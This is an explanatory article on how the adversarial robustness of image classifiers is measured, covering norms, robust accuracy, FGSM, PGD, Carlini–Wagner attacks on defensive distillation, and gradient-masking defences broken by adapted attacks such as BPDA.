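# How the adversarial robustness of image classifiers is measured, and the limits of norm-bounded defences

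## What an adversarial example is and how robustness is scored

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose so that the classifier gives it a wrong label while its true label stays the same. The perturbation, the pixel-by-pixel difference between the altered image and the original, can be too small for a person to notice. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) opens with an illustration in which a network labels a picture "panda" but gives an incorrect label to a copy that looks identical to the human eye.

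Attacks of this kind predate the term "adversarial example". Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which dates from 2013 but was posted later, disguised malicious PDF files by following the gradient of a detector's score, which measures how the score responds to each input feature. They kept each altered file within a maximum distance of the original. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and found an adversarial example for every image they tried, on every network they studied. They also compared their perturbations with random noise on handwritten digits whose pixels run from 0 to 1. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but a classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced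 accuracy to zero.

### The images and the threat model

Most of the tests described here use one of two public image sets, MNIST or CIFAR-10. *The MNIST Database*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, documents 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, each labelled from 0 to 9. Each image is a grid of 28 by 28 grey-level pixels, or 784 numbers. The files store values from 0 to 255, which robustness researchers usually divide by 255 to give a range from 0 to 1, and they show the digits in white (1) on black (0). CIFAR-10 is harder to classify. *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, by Krizhevsky, describes 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, including airplanes, cats, frogs and trucks, with 10,000 of the images set aside for testing. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so an image has 3,072 numbers, and the norms below treat each number as a separate pixel.

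A robustness score is meaningful only with a threat model, which states what the attacker may do. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) divide the threat model into the attacker's goals (which wrong answers count as success), capabilities (how far the image may change) and knowledge (what the attacker knows about the classifier). They follow Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography and assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, because its designers cannot count on keeping the method secret.

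### Four sizes for one perturbation

For images the usual limit on capability is a cap on the size of the perturbation. Write $\delta = x' - x$ for the difference between the altered image $x'$ and the original $x$, with one entry $\delta_i$ per pixel. Four measures of size, called norms, are in common use:

$$\|\delta\|_0 = \text{number of } i \text{ with } \delta_i \neq 0, \qquad \|\delta\|_1 = \sum_i |\delta_i|,$$

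$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|.$$

L0 is not strictly a norm, but researchers call it one. The four norms can rank the same two perturbations in opposite orders, for example shifting every pixel of an MNIST digit by 0.3 and turning four black pixels white.

| Perturbation | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 on each of 784 pixels | 784 | 235.2 | 8.4 | 0.3 |
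| Four pixels from 0 to 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The L2 figure in the first row is $0.3 \times \sqrt{784} = 0.3 \times 28$. The four white pixels are less than a quarter of the size of the overall shift in L2 but more than three times its size in L-infinity, so a rule that caps L-infinity at 0.3 excludes them.

For an image with $n$ values the norms obey

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \|\delta\|_2 \le \sqrt{n}\,\|\delta\|_\infty .$$

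Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2018), in *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence*, use the right-hand side to find the greatest L2 length that an L-infinity limit permits. It is 8.4 for MNIST at 0.3, and 443/255, or about 1.74, for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The left-hand side gives the much weaker guarantee that carries over to L2. A classifier that withstands every L-infinity perturbation up to 0.3 is guaranteed to withstand L2 perturbations only up to 0.3, because an attacker with a slightly larger L2 limit could change a single pixel by more than 0.3, which is outside the tested region.

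Epsilon ($\epsilon$) is the largest perturbation that a threat model allows, measured in its chosen norm. The two limits just mentioned, 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 (about 0.031) for CIFAR-10, are the common L-infinity choices. The MNIST limit is nearly ten times larger because MNIST pixels are almost all ink or no ink, and people can often still read a digit after noise of 0.3. On CIFAR-10, as Carlini and colleagues note, noise of 0.2 makes most images unrecognisable. At an epsilon of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The classifier must then give every image the same answer, which is right for exactly 10% of CIFAR-10's evenly divided test set, so no classifier can score higher under this attack. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) points to an earlier paper that overlooked this limit and reported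 an impossible 70% accuracy at an epsilon of 0.7.

A norm limit is only a rough measure of whether two images look the same to a person, and Carlini and colleagues call it highly limited as a model of real threats. They defend its use because it gives a precise claim that an experiment can refute, and because a classifier that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. An attack refutes the claim only if it stays within the stated limit. If the designers of a defence claim robustness up to an L2 length of 1.5, an adversarial example with a perturbation of length 3 does not refute that claim, even if it changes each pixel only slightly.

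### Robust accuracy and minimum distance

Ordinary accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier $f$ labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly whatever the attacker does within epsilon. For $N$ test images $x_i$ with true labels $y_i$,

$$\text{robust accuracy}(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\; \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\big],$$

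where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, and $x_i+\delta$ must stay between 0 and 1. The minimum makes each image all-or-nothing: one successful perturbation among all those allowed brings its term to 0. The outer sum is an average over images. Mądry and colleagues write the same idea with a loss $L$, a number that grows as the classifier's probability for the true label shrinks, and take the average over images of the largest loss within epsilon.

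The outer average is easy to estimate from a sample, but the inner worst case is not. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, where a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. A tester therefore has to search for bad perturbations, and this search is called an attack. An exact search is usually infeasible for a modern network, so the attack is a heuristic that may miss bad perturbations that exist.

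A successful attack proves that an image is not robust, and anyone can check the result by measuring the perturbation and running the classifier on the altered image. When an attack fails, there may be no adversarial example within epsilon, but the search may also have been too short or had a bug, or the network's gradients may have misled it, a condition called gradient masking. The failure alone does not show which explanation is right. Accuracy under any real attack is therefore at least as high as robust accuracy, and Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) warn in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* that such an upper bound can give a false sense of security. Testing more images does not remove this bias in the defence's favour. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, contrast this with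 ordinary testing, where the error on held-out images is an unbiased estimate of the true error. A lower bound on robust accuracy requires mathematical proof that images are robust, and the share of images with such a proof is the certified accuracy.

Several attacks together can give a tighter upper bound on robust accuracy than the best one alone, if the tester counts an image as robust only when every attack fails on it. Suppose that in a set of 100 images, one attack succeeds on images 1 to 10 and another on images 6 to 15. Each attack alone gives a bound of 90%, but both fail on only 85 images, so robust accuracy is at most 85%.

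The other common score drops the fixed epsilon and measures, for each image, the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's answer. This is the minimum adversarial distance, and papers report its mean or median over the test set. Attacks also bound it from above, since an adversarial example at distance 2 shows that the minimum is no more than 2. A correctly classified image counts as robust at epsilon exactly when its minimum distance is greater than epsilon, so a full list of distances gives robust accuracy at every epsilon. The mean or median alone does not, and it can rank classifiers differently from robust accuracy. If classifier A has a minimum distance of 0.29 for every image, and classifier B has 0.1 for 60% of images and 0.4 for the rest, A has the larger mean (0.29 against 0.22) and the larger median. At an epsilon of 0.2, A's robust accuracy is 100% and B's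 is 40%, but at 0.3, A's falls to zero while B's stays at 40%.

### The fast gradient sign method

The simplest attack in wide use comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It treats the loss as if it were a straight-line function of the pixels near $x$. The best use of an L-infinity allowance is then to move every pixel by the full epsilon, upward where the gradient of the loss is positive and downward where it is negative:

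$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big).$$

The method needs only one gradient computation, and it works because many tiny changes add up. In a linear classifier whose $n$ weights have average magnitude $m$, this perturbation moves the score by $\epsilon m n$. With 784 pixels, weights of average magnitude 0.05 and an epsilon of 0.25, the score shifts by 9.8. If each pixel instead moves by 0.25 in a random direction, the changes mostly cancel and the score typically shifts by only about 0.35. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell the digit 3 from the digit 7. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on clean images to 99% on images attacked with an epsilon of 0.25.

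For a linear two-class model, no perturbation within epsilon increases the loss more than the one the fast gradient sign method finds. A deep network is nonlinear, so the gradient at $x$ may be a poor guide to the loss at a distance of 0.3. The usual remedy is to take small steps and recompute the gradient after each one.

### Projected gradient descent

*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) introduced an iterated version of the fast gradient sign method. Mądry and colleagues added random starting points, and the result, projected gradient descent (PGD), is now the standard attack.

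1. Choose a random starting point $x^0$ within epsilon of the original image $x$.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point and move every pixel by a step size $\alpha$ in the direction of its sign.
3. Project, which means returning any pixel that has left the allowed set to the nearest allowed value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times, and record a success if the classifier's answer is wrong.
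5. Restart from a new random point. An image counts as robust only if every restart fails.

Steps 2 and 3 together are

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t,y))\big).$$

Under an L-infinity limit, the projection $\Pi$ clips each pixel value $v$ to $\min\{1,\; x_i+\epsilon,\; \max\{0,\; x_i-\epsilon,\; v\}\}$, which keeps the pixel within epsilon of its original value $x_i$ and inside the valid range. Although the attack is called projected gradient descent, each gradient step aims to increase the loss.

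An example with two-pixel images shows how two steps of the attack work. Let the score be $s(x) = 3x_1 - 2x_2 - 0.5$, with class A for positive scores and class B otherwise, and let the loss for an image of class A be $\log(1+e^{-s})$. The image $x = (0.6, 0.5)$ belongs to class A and has a score of 0.3, so the classifier labels it correctly. Epsilon is 0.1, so the first pixel may range from 0.5 to 0.7 and the second from 0.4 to 0.6. The step size is 0.08, and the random start is $(0.65, 0.48)$, which has a score of 0.49. The loss grows as the score falls, so the loss gradient has signs $(-,+)$ everywhere.

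The first step leads to $(0.57, 0.56)$. Both pixels are within their limits, the score is 0.09, and the answer is still A, so a tester who stopped here would have counted the image as robust. The second step leads to $(0.49, 0.64)$, which is out of bounds in both pixels. Projection brings it back to $(0.50, 0.60)$, where the score is $-0.2$ and the answer is B. Because this classifier is linear, the fast gradient sign method reaches the same corner from $x$ in one step. The minimum adversarial distance can also be calculated directly. In L-infinity it is the original score divided by the sum of the weights' magnitudes, $0.3/5 = 0.06$, and in L2 it is the score divided by the weights' Euclidean norm, $0.3/\sqrt{13} \approx 0.083$. The image is therefore robust at an epsilon of 0.05 but not at 0.1.

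On a real network, the measured accuracy depends on the attack's settings. Mądry and colleagues attacked an MNIST network that they had hardened by adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples made against the network as it learns. At an epsilon of 0.3, the fast gradient sign method left 95.6% of test images correctly classified. PGD left 93.2% with 40 steps of 0.01 and 91.8% with 100 steps. Twenty restarts of the 100-step attack lowered the figure to 89.3%. The stronger attacks lowered the upper bound on robustness, although the network stayed the same. The extra steps may have helped partly because 40 steps of 0.01 move a pixel at most 0.4, so a pixel that starts at one edge of its allowed range can't reach the other edge, 0.6 away.

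Mądry and colleagues thought PGD came close to the best any gradient-based attack could do. They had run it from 100,000 random starting points around individual test images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They acknowledged that there might be isolated worse points that this search would miss. Gowal and colleagues later reduced the accuracy of the Mądry group's public MNIST challenge network to 88.21% using ordinary PGD with better-tuned settings. They found that the usual sign steps of about a tenth of epsilon were sub-optimal on every dataset and model they tested. They prefer to start with Adam, an adaptive optimiser, using a shrinking step size and a loss computed from the logits, the raw class scores before the network turns them into probabilities.

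### What the attacker aims for and what the attacker knows

The attacks described so far are untargeted, meaning that they push the image away from its true label and accept any wrong one. A targeted attack seeks one particular wrong class, $y_{\text{target}}$, by reducing the loss for that class, so the update before projection becomes $x^t - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y_{\text{target}}))$. Kurakin and colleagues wanted a targeted attack for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with many similar classes, because untargeted attacks there tended to produce uninteresting errors, such as confusing one breed of sled dog with another. They targeted the class to which the network gave the lowest probability.

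Success rates for targeted and untargeted attacks are not comparable. If a targeted attack aims for "airplane" and the classifier labels a picture of a dog "truck", the attack has failed, but the image still counts against robust accuracy. The untargeted attack has the easier task in principle, but lowering the score of the right class and raising that of a wrong one are different searches, and either can get stuck where the other does not. The hardened MNIST network classified 92.7% of images correctly under a 40-step targeted attack, compared with 93.2% under an untargeted attack of the same length.

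Both kinds need gradients, so they require a white-box attacker, who has full knowledge of the classifier. An attacker without that access can build a substitute classifier, compute adversarial examples on it and try them on the real target. This transfer attack works because different networks share many of their mistakes. Szegedy and colleagues made perturbations strong enough to fool one small MNIST network on every image, then tested the perturbed images on a second network of a different size, which got 20.3% of them wrong. When they made the perturbations for the second network instead, the first got 6.6% wrong. Random noise of greater magnitude caused no errors on either network.

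A transfer attack gives only a loose bound on a classifier's accuracy under attack. The 100-step PGD attack with 20 restarts reduced the hardened MNIST network's accuracy to 89.3%, but only to 95.7% when Mądry and colleagues computed the perturbations on a separately trained copy. The gap can be far wider. Uesato and colleagues describe a defended model that lost almost no accuracy to transferred examples, although its true accuracy under attack was 0%. Transfer attacks are still worth running as a check on the white-box result. An attacker with full knowledge could also use a substitute model, so the white-box attack should do at least as well on nearly every image. If transferred examples fool the classifier where the white-box attack failed, the white-box attack is at fault, and gradient masking is the first thing to suspect.

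## Carlini and Wagner's test of defensive distillation

Defensive distillation is a training method that made neural networks seem almost immune to the attacks of its time. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, reported that it cut one attack's success rate on MNIST from 95.89% to 0.45%. Less than a year later, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, described attacks that always made networks trained this way output the class the attacker chose.

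### Training at a high temperature

The last layer of most classifiers is a softmax, which turns the logits $z$ into probabilities. Defensive distillation adds a temperature $T$ to it:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Ordinary networks use $T=1$, and a higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. With two classes and logits of 4 and 2, the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12 at $T=1$ but about 0.52 and 0.48 at $T=20$.

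Distillation began as a way to compress a large network by training a smaller one to imitate its outputs. In defensive distillation, both networks have the same architecture.

1. Train a first network on the ordinary labels, with the softmax at a high temperature.
2. Run it on every training image and record its probabilities, still at that temperature, as "soft labels".
3. Train a second network on the soft labels at the same temperature.
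4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network to classify new images.

A soft label can record that a badly written 7 also looks somewhat like a 1. Papernot and colleagues expected this extra information to keep the second network from fitting its training images too tightly. They also showed that, for fixed logits, a higher temperature shrinks the gradient of every output probability. They thought training would build this lower sensitivity into the network's weights, so that it would remain after the temperature was returned to $T=1$, but they said this step needed further formal analysis.

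They tested the defence with the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), an L0 attack that repeatedly picks the pixels with the most influence on the target class and sets them to an extreme value. For each dataset, they took 100 test images and tried to turn each one into all nine wrong classes, for a total of 900 attempts. An attempt failed if it needed to change more than 112 of the image's values. At $T=100$, the success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, while accuracy on clean images barely changed. Papernot and McDaniel (2016) followed up in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* by testing the fast gradient sign method on MNIST at an epsilon of 0.3, where the attack's success rate dropped from 88.03% to below 1.5%.

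Papernot and colleagues acknowledged that other attacks might still work, but they did not expect an arms race. They wrote that even if an attacker knew of the defence, it was "not clear how he could exploit this".

### Why the gradient disappears

Training changes the logits, which the argument about sensitivity treats as fixed. At $T=100$ the softmax divides every logit by 100, so the network can give confident answers only by learning logits about 100 times larger. Carlini and Wagner (2016) measured this on MNIST in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. The absolute values of an image's logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and to 482 in a distilled one. When the temperature returns to 1, the softmax no longer scales these larger logits down.

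Suppose an ordinary two-class network gives the right class a logit 8 higher than the other class's. The usual cross-entropy loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network assigns to the right class. The loss's gradient with respect to that class's logit has magnitude $1-p$, here about 0.0003, which is small but usable. If distillation increases the gap to 800, the magnitude falls to about $10^{-347}$. A 32-bit floating-point number cannot hold a positive value below about $10^{-45}$, so the computer stores zero, and the fast gradient sign method has no direction in which to move any pixel.

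The small gradients of a distilled network are a case of gradient masking and not evidence of robustness, though Papernot and colleagues took them as a sign of a smoother classifier. The mean gradient of the network distilled at $T=100$ was below $10^{-40}$ on 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images for the undistilled network. Changing the temperature divides all the logits by the same positive number, which never changes which of them is largest. A distilled network therefore gives every possible image the same label at $T=1$ as at $T=100$, and it has the same adversarial examples at both temperatures, even though the gradient vanishes when the temperature drops from 100 to 1.

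Carlini and Wagner first broke the defence by repairing JSMA. They divided the logits by $T$ before the softmax, took the gradient of the resulting probabilities and simplified the rule for choosing pixels. The repaired attack reached its target on 96.4% of MNIST images at $T=100$, changing about 36 pixels on average. On an ordinary network, it succeeded 86% of the time and changed an average of 45 pixels. They noted that the comparison is not entirely fair, because they had adjusted the attack to suit distilled networks.

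### The loss on logits

Their second paper replaced JSMA with a new attack. PGD looks for the largest loss within a fixed epsilon, whereas this attack looks for the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier answer with a chosen target class $t$. A label jumps abruptly from one class to another, which gives an optimiser nothing to follow. Carlini and Wagner therefore put a smoother quantity $f$ in its place and minimised

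$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\, f(x+\delta),$$

where the constant $c$ sets how much reaching the target matters compared with keeping the perturbation small. Writing $Z(x')_i$ for the logit of class $i$ on the altered image $x'$, the loss is

$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big).$$

The inner difference is the highest score among the other classes minus the target's score, so it becomes negative once the target is ahead. The confidence margin $\kappa$ (kappa) sets how far ahead the target must be before the loss stops falling.

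For example, an image of a 7 might have logits of 12 for the 7, 7 for the 2, 4 for the 3 and lower values for everything else. If the target is 2, the loss is $12-7=5$. If a perturbation changes the first two logits to 8 and 10.5, the classifier labels the image a 2, and the difference is $8-10.5=-2.5$. With $\kappa=0$ the loss is $\max(-2.5,\,0)=0$, so only the size of the perturbation is left to reduce. With $\kappa=5$ the loss is $-2.5$, and it can keep falling until the logit for the 2 is 5 above the next highest.

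If distillation multiplies these logits by 100, the starting loss is 500 instead of 5. Its gradient does not vanish, because the loss still changes by one unit for each unit of change in either leading logit. A smaller $c$ can make up for the difference in scale.

Carlini and Wagner chose this form after comparing seven candidates on MNIST. In one version of the test, three that used the output probabilities directly reached only 44% to 55% of randomly chosen targets, whereas the logit difference reached all of them. The probability-based losses did worse because no single $c$ suits the whole search. For one such loss, the gradient averaged about $2^{-20}$ at the original image and $2^{-1}$ at the nearest adversarial example, which is about 500,000 times larger. If $c$ is large enough to start the search, the loss therefore outweighs the size term as soon as the image begins to change.

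### Finding the constant

A simplified case shows the effect of $c$. Suppose that a perturbation of length $d$ reduces the gap of 5 in the example at a steady rate of 10 per unit of length, so the gap closes at $d=0.5$. With $\kappa=0$, the attack minimises $d^2 + c\max(5-10d,\,0)$. For $c$ below 0.1, the minimum is at $d=5c$, which is too short to close the gap. At $c=0.05$, for example, the search stops at $d=0.25$, where half the gap remains. For $c$ of 0.1 or more, the minimum is at $d=0.5$.

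In this simple case, any larger constant would work equally well. On a real network, a large $c$ makes the first steps greedy, and the search can settle on a needlessly large perturbation. Carlini and Wagner therefore use binary search to find the smallest $c$ for which the attack succeeds, trying a smaller value after a success and a larger one after a failure. For 70% of images, the distance found this way was within 5% of the best that any $c$ gave, and for 98% it was within 30%.

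Pixels must also stay between 0 and 1. The attack ensures this without clipping by writing each altered pixel as $\tfrac12(\tanh w_i + 1)$, which lies in that range for every $w_i$, so the Adam optimiser can adjust the $w_i$ freely. Like PGD with restarts, the attack runs from several random points near the original image. At the end it rounds every pixel to one of the 256 values that an image file can store. Rounding matters because some of the perturbations change pixels by only a few grey levels.

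### Versions for the three norms

The L2 attack uses the objective above. The L0 distance has no useful gradient, so the L0 attack works by elimination. It runs the L2 attack, estimates how much each pixel's change helped lower the loss, then resets the pixel that helped least to its original value and keeps it fixed. It repeats this with the remaining pixels until the L2 attack fails. JSMA instead starts with no changed pixels and adds them.

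L-infinity has a different problem, because only the largest change counts. If one pixel has moved by 0.50 and another by 0.49, the gradient of the norm pushes back only on the first. The second can then overtake it, and the search swings between the two. Carlini and Wagner replaced the norm with a penalty on every change above a threshold $\tau$:

$$c\,f(x+\delta) + \sum_i \max(\delta_i - \tau,\, 0).$$

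The threshold starts at 1 and falls by 10% each time the search brings all the changes below it. In both of these versions, the constant starts very low and doubles until the attack succeeds. There was no L1 version until the later elastic-net attack added an L1 term to the objective.

### Three ways to choose the target

A targeted attack needs a target, and the choice strongly affects the measured distance. Carlini and Wagner report three figures:

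- **Average case:** pick one wrong class at random.
- **Best case:** attack every wrong class and keep the easiest.
- **Worst case:** attack every wrong class and keep the hardest.

The following L2 distances, invented for illustration, are the smallest perturbations that turn one image of a 4 into each other digit.

| Target | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
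| Distance | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.9 |

The best case is 0.9, with 9 as the target, and the worst case is 2.6, with 0 as the target. The average case depends on which target is drawn, but its expected value is the mean of the nine distances, 1.8. Under a limit of 1.6, the best-case attack succeeds, the worst-case attack fails, and an attack with a randomly drawn target has a one-in-three chance of success.

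Robust accuracy depends on the best-case figure, which is the size of the smallest change that makes the classifier wrong in any way. The average case measures the change needed to reach a wrong class chosen without regard to difficulty, and the worst case measures the change that is enough to reach whichever wrong class the attacker wants. "Best" and "worst" are from the attacker's point of view, so a defender should worry most about the best case. Carlini and Wagner regard an untargeted attack as a faster but often less accurate substitute for the best-case attack. Gowal and colleagues later designed a single untargeted attack that cycles through the wrong classes.

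### Results on plain and distilled networks

Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the defence with the original network designs and $T=100$, then attacked the first 1,000 test images of each dataset. Every attack succeeded on every image, for plain and distilled networks alike, while all the earlier attacks they tried failed on the distilled ones. An attack with no size limit should always succeed, if only by turning the image into a real example of another class. For that reason Carlini and colleagues advise testers to judge such attacks by distance. The mean distances, with $\kappa=0$, were:

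| Norm | Target | MNIST, plain | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, plain | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Best case | 8.5 | 10 | 5.9 | 7.4 |
| L0 | Average case | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L0 | Worst case | 33 | 36 | 24 | 29 |
| L2 | Best case | 1.36 | 1.7 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| L2 | Average case | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L2 | Worst case | 2.60 | 2.9 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| L-infinity | Best case | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.0092 | 0.002 |
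| L-infinity | Average case | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |
| L-infinity | Worst case | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.019 | 0.038 |

L0 here counts a colour pixel once, however many of its three values change. The CIFAR-10 networks were about 80% accurate, and an image that is already misclassified has a best-case distance of zero, which lowers the mean best-case distances. The figure of 0.002 is probably a misprint, because it is about half of one grey level and the other two L-infinity distances on CIFAR-10 roughly doubled with distillation.

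On MNIST, the defence added very little robustness. Using JSMA, Papernot and colleagues had estimated that distillation at $T=20$ raised the number of pixels an attacker must change to reach the easiest target class from about 12 to about 108 out of 784. Under Carlini and Wagner's stronger L0 attack, the number rose only from 8.5 to 10. In L2, the average-case distance rose by a quarter, to 2.2. By comparison, the median distance from an MNIST digit to the nearest image with a different label is just under 9, according to Carlini and colleagues.

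Carlini and Wagner describe their L0 and L2 attacks as only slightly less effective on distilled networks. This is a fair summary for MNIST but less so for CIFAR-10, where the average-case L2 distance rose by about 80%, to 0.60. Even so, a change of that size, spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values, shifts each value by less than three grey levels out of 255.

The new attack does not always find the smallest distance. On the plain CIFAR-10 network, the older iterated gradient sign method found a best-case L-infinity distance of 0.0078, smaller than the new attack's 0.0092.

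Carlini and Wagner tested this explanation in two further experiments. First, they trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. JSMA's success rate fell rapidly as the temperature rose, as Papernot and colleagues had found, but the mean distance found by the L2 attack was unrelated to temperature (a correlation of −0.05). They then used $\kappa$ to make transfer attacks, which need no gradient from the distilled network. With $\kappa=0$, an adversarial example barely crosses the boundary of the network it was made on, so another network may well still label it correctly. Raising $\kappa$ increases the margin and makes the example more likely to transfer. Nearly all examples transferred between two ordinary networks at a $\kappa$ of about 20, but transfer from an ordinary network to a distilled one required a $\kappa$ of 40 to reach 100%.

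Dividing the logits by $T$ restores a usable gradient, but the fast gradient sign method still did poorly against distilled networks after this change, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

### The limits of testing with existing attacks

The original evaluation measured how well two older attacks worked on networks with very large logits. JSMA had been designed to use the logits, but Papernot and colleagues switched to the output probabilities when they attacked distilled networks, so the gradients vanished. The logit version also fails, because it gives the same weight to a change in any logit, even that of a class the network has no chance of predicting, and large logits magnify this flaw. Neither failure means that adversarial examples are rare or far from the original images.

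Carlini and Wagner concluded that designers should find out why an attack fails on their defence and whether a small modification would make it work. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) similarly defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is fully specified and limited only by the threat model. Carlini and colleagues recommend the Carlini–Wagner attack as a starting point for L2 tests, but warn that any attack run at its default settings may fail on a new defence for reasons unrelated to robustness.

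In *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), Papernot and McDaniel, who had helped design the original method, acknowledged that attackers could now evade it and named gradient masking and transfer as the causes. They proposed a revised version that keeps the temperature at 1 and adds a class for suspicious inputs, and they called their MNIST evaluation of it preliminary.

The temperature effect has since reappeared without distillation. In *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification*, Xuan, Yang and Li (2025) trained an ordinary CIFAR-10 network at a temperature of 100 and attacked it at a temperature of 1. Under 20-step PGD with an L-infinity epsilon of 8/255, it kept 94.29% accuracy, whereas a network trained at a temperature of 1 fell to zero. They present this as a gain in robustness against untargeted attacks, and acknowledge that it does not extend to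 targeted ones. But a Carlini–Wagner attack with the same epsilon reduced the network's accuracy to 37.32%, so its robust accuracy is at most 37.32%. The true figure is probably lower, since the same attack left 19.19% accuracy on the network trained at a temperature of 1, which PGD had reduced to zero.

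## Defences that passed weak tests and failed adapted ones

Defensive distillation was an early case of gradient masking, a common fault in defences. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined all nine papers accepted to the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven of the nine defences relied on gradient masking. New attacks broke six of these completely and one partly, while staying within the threat model that each paper had set.

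For four of the seven, accuracy before and after was:

| Defence | Images and norm | Designers' figure | Under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 0.031 | 50% | 0% |
| The same, with adversarial training | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 0.031 | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet, L2 | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, L-infinity 0.031 | 32.8% | 0% |
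| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 0.031 | 46% | 9% |

Of the other three defences, stochastic activation pruning fell to 0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and a detection method based on local intrinsic dimensionality fell to 5%, both at a perturbation limit of 0.031. Defense-GAN, tested on MNIST, kept 55%. The two methods without masking both used adversarial training, and their robustness claims held up. The network of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% on CIFAR-10 at 0.031. Cascade adversarial training kept 15% at 0.015, close to the 16% its designers had reported.

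Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that results from a defence's design rather than from what a network learns in training. They describe three kinds. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because the defence includes a step with no useful derivative. Stochastic gradients change between runs because the defence is random. Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long computations, where the product of many derivatives becomes close to zero or extremely large.

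### A stand-in on the backward pass

A network computes its scores in a forward pass, from the pixels to the output. It computes the gradient in a backward pass, which multiplies the derivatives of all the steps in reverse order. If a defence first cleans the image with a function $g$ and then applies a classifier $f$, a zero derivative in $g$ makes the whole gradient zero.

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) keeps the real $g$ on the forward pass and replaces it with a smooth stand-in on the backward pass. Most cleaning steps return an image close to the original, so the simplest stand-in is the identity function, which leaves the image unchanged and has a derivative of 1. The attack then uses

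$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_u f(u)\,\big|_{u=g(x)} .$$

For example, suppose a defence rounds each pixel to one decimal place before passing the image to the two-pixel classifier used earlier to illustrate PGD. The classifier's score is $3x_1-2x_2-0.5$, with class A for positive scores, and the image $(0.6, 0.5)$ has a score of 0.3. The derivative of rounding is zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it does not exist, so PGD gets a gradient of zero and leaves the image unchanged.

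With BPDA, an epsilon of 0.1 and a step size of 0.04, the attack runs as follows, starting from the image itself:

1. The forward pass rounds the image to $(0.6, 0.5)$, and the answer is A.
2. The backward pass ignores the rounding and gives a loss gradient of about $(-1.28, 0.85)$. The image moves to $(0.56, 0.54)$.
3. This rounds back to $(0.6, 0.5)$, so the score is still 0.3. The gradient is also the same, and the next step leads to $(0.52, 0.58)$.
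4. The new image rounds to $(0.5, 0.6)$, which has a score of $-0.2$, and the answer is B.

Each pixel has moved by 0.08, which is within the limit. In this example, rounding made the image slightly easier to misclassify. A change of just over 0.05 in both pixels is now enough, whereas the minimum distance without rounding was 0.06.

BPDA uses the stand-in only on the backward pass. If the stand-in also replaces $g$ on the forward pass, the attack targets a different classifier from the one being tested. Athalye and colleagues found that using it on both passes failed completely against PixelDefend and was many times less effective against thermometer encoding. BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack because each gradient is slightly inaccurate.

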